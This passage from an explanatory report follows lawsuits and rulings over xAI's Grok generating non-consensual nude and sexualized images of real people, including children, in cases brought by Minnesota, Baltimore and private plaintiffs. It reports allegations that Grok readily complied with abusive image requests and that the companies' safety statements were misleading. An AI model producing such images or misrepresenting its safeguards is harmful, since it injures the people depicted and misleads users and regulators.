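They matter more for the images. In May 2026, Minnesota passed a law that forbids companies to let users turn a picture of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part that the original did not show. State officials can fine a company $500,000 per violation, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts speech because of its content. A law that does so usually has to survive strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that no less restrictive measure would work.

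Minnesota replied in its brief that a tool for making images isn't speech, citing a 2025 ruling in Florida, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that treated a chatbot app as a product. It argued that even if speech were involved, the law regulates a function and should face a less demanding legal test. It also argued that xAI couldn't sue on behalf of users who want to nudify people, because xAI says it bans those users.

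The companies' Section 230 defense is in tension with their free-speech defense. Section 230 protects them only if the images are the users' work, but their claim to free-speech rights of their own is stronger if the images are partly theirs. xAI tried to avoid this problem by arguing that Minnesota's law is so broad that anyone it affects may challenge it on everyone's behalf. This is a recognized kind of argument, but Minnesota says xAI doesn't meet the conditions for it.

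The district judge, Donovan Frank, refused on 4 September to suspend Minnesota's AI nudification law, mainly because xAI had not shown irreparable harm. He wrote that the company would have sued sooner if it had truly feared such harm, in a passage quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and did not decide the free-speech question.

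On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court above him, put the law on hold while the case continues. Courts deciding whether to pause a law consider whether the challenger is likely to win, so the order is an encouraging sign for xAI, though it isn't a ruling that the law is unconstitutional. Mike Masnick, a critic of both Musk and nudification apps, shares xAI's objection, arguing in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) that the law was not narrowly tailored.

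None of this would help much against Virginia, which is suing over what the companies said rather than enforcing a ban on a kind of image. Oregon's claim that Grok was unconscionable without better safeguards is more vulnerable, because Oregon is asking a court to penalize the companies for offering a tool. Any injunction ordering changes to Grok would face the same objection.

xAI's evidence in Minnesota could also work against it elsewhere. It told the court it would suspend features for users in Minnesota, and Minnesota's brief cites its testimony that it can switch off the image-editing feature selectively. The companies would therefore struggle to argue that an order protecting people in Virginia or Oregon was technically impossible.

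### What has happened in the earlier lawsuits over Grok?

The reported rulings in the private cases concern where the cases should be heard and whether plaintiffs can stay anonymous. They don't settle whether Section 230 covers Grok's images or whether the safety statements were misleading.

#### Baltimore's consumer protection suit

Baltimore's lawsuit, filed on 24 March 2026, most closely resembles the states' cases. The city argues that X's ban on non-consensual sexual content and xAI's ban on sexualized depictions of real people were "false or misleading when made", and that the companies marketed Grok as a general-purpose assistant without disclosing its risks. According to Stempel at Reuters, the city wants unspecified fines and an injunction requiring changes to Grok's design.

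News coverage of Baltimore's case reports no ruling so far. A decision on whether the city's claims can go ahead would be useful to Virginia and Oregon, since the court would have to address many of the same statements. The decision wouldn't bind either state, because Baltimore is suing under its own ordinance in a Maryland court.

#### The January class action

Jane Doe's case in San Jose now has four plaintiffs, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. One, a New Jersey man, found two altered versions of a shirtless photo he had posted. Another, known as South Carolina Roe, learned in February that police had arrested her father on charges involving child sexual abuse material. She alleges that he used Grok to sexualize childhood pictures of her, which never appeared on X.

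xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to move the case to northern Texas, where X's terms have directed users to sue since November 2024. It said the three plaintiffs who use X had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of new terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had not produced a screenshot of the sign-up screens or specified which plaintiff saw which. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that X's choice of court was "a form of judge shopping", since X's headquarters aren't in that district. He also said courts are inconsistent about whether people are bound by updated terms, and that the design of the screen matters a great deal.

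On 30 July Judge Pitts let the women keep using pseudonyms because he found their fears of retaliation reasonable, according to *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026). In late September he refused to transfer their case or pause it for related criminal proceedings, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Another woman who sued over nude pictures made with Grok was less successful. In July a New York judge refused to delay the transfer of her suit to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026).

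Virginia and Oregon are suing as states, not as users, so X's terms are unlikely to send their cases to Texas. The companies could still try to move them to federal court. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that OpenAI recently failed to keep a consumer protection suit by Florida in federal court.

#### The Tennessee teenagers' suit

The three teenagers amended their complaint on 7 July to add a plaintiff from Wisconsin, Jane Doe 4, and a second defendant, Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of negligence, defective design, creating a public nuisance, producing child sexual abuse material and benefiting from sex trafficking. Michigan Public's July report mentions no ruling on these claims.

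The amendment complicates the original case against xAI. The teenagers first said an outside app had used xAI's model to make the pictures of them, and they now allege that the app also relied on Stability AI's tools. Both could be true, since an app can run on more than one model, but the teenagers will have to show which model made which pictures. Jane Doe 4 doesn't have this problem, because she says her stepfather used Grok itself. Her lawyer says investigators told her that he chose Grok because it was more responsive to his prompts than other AI models.
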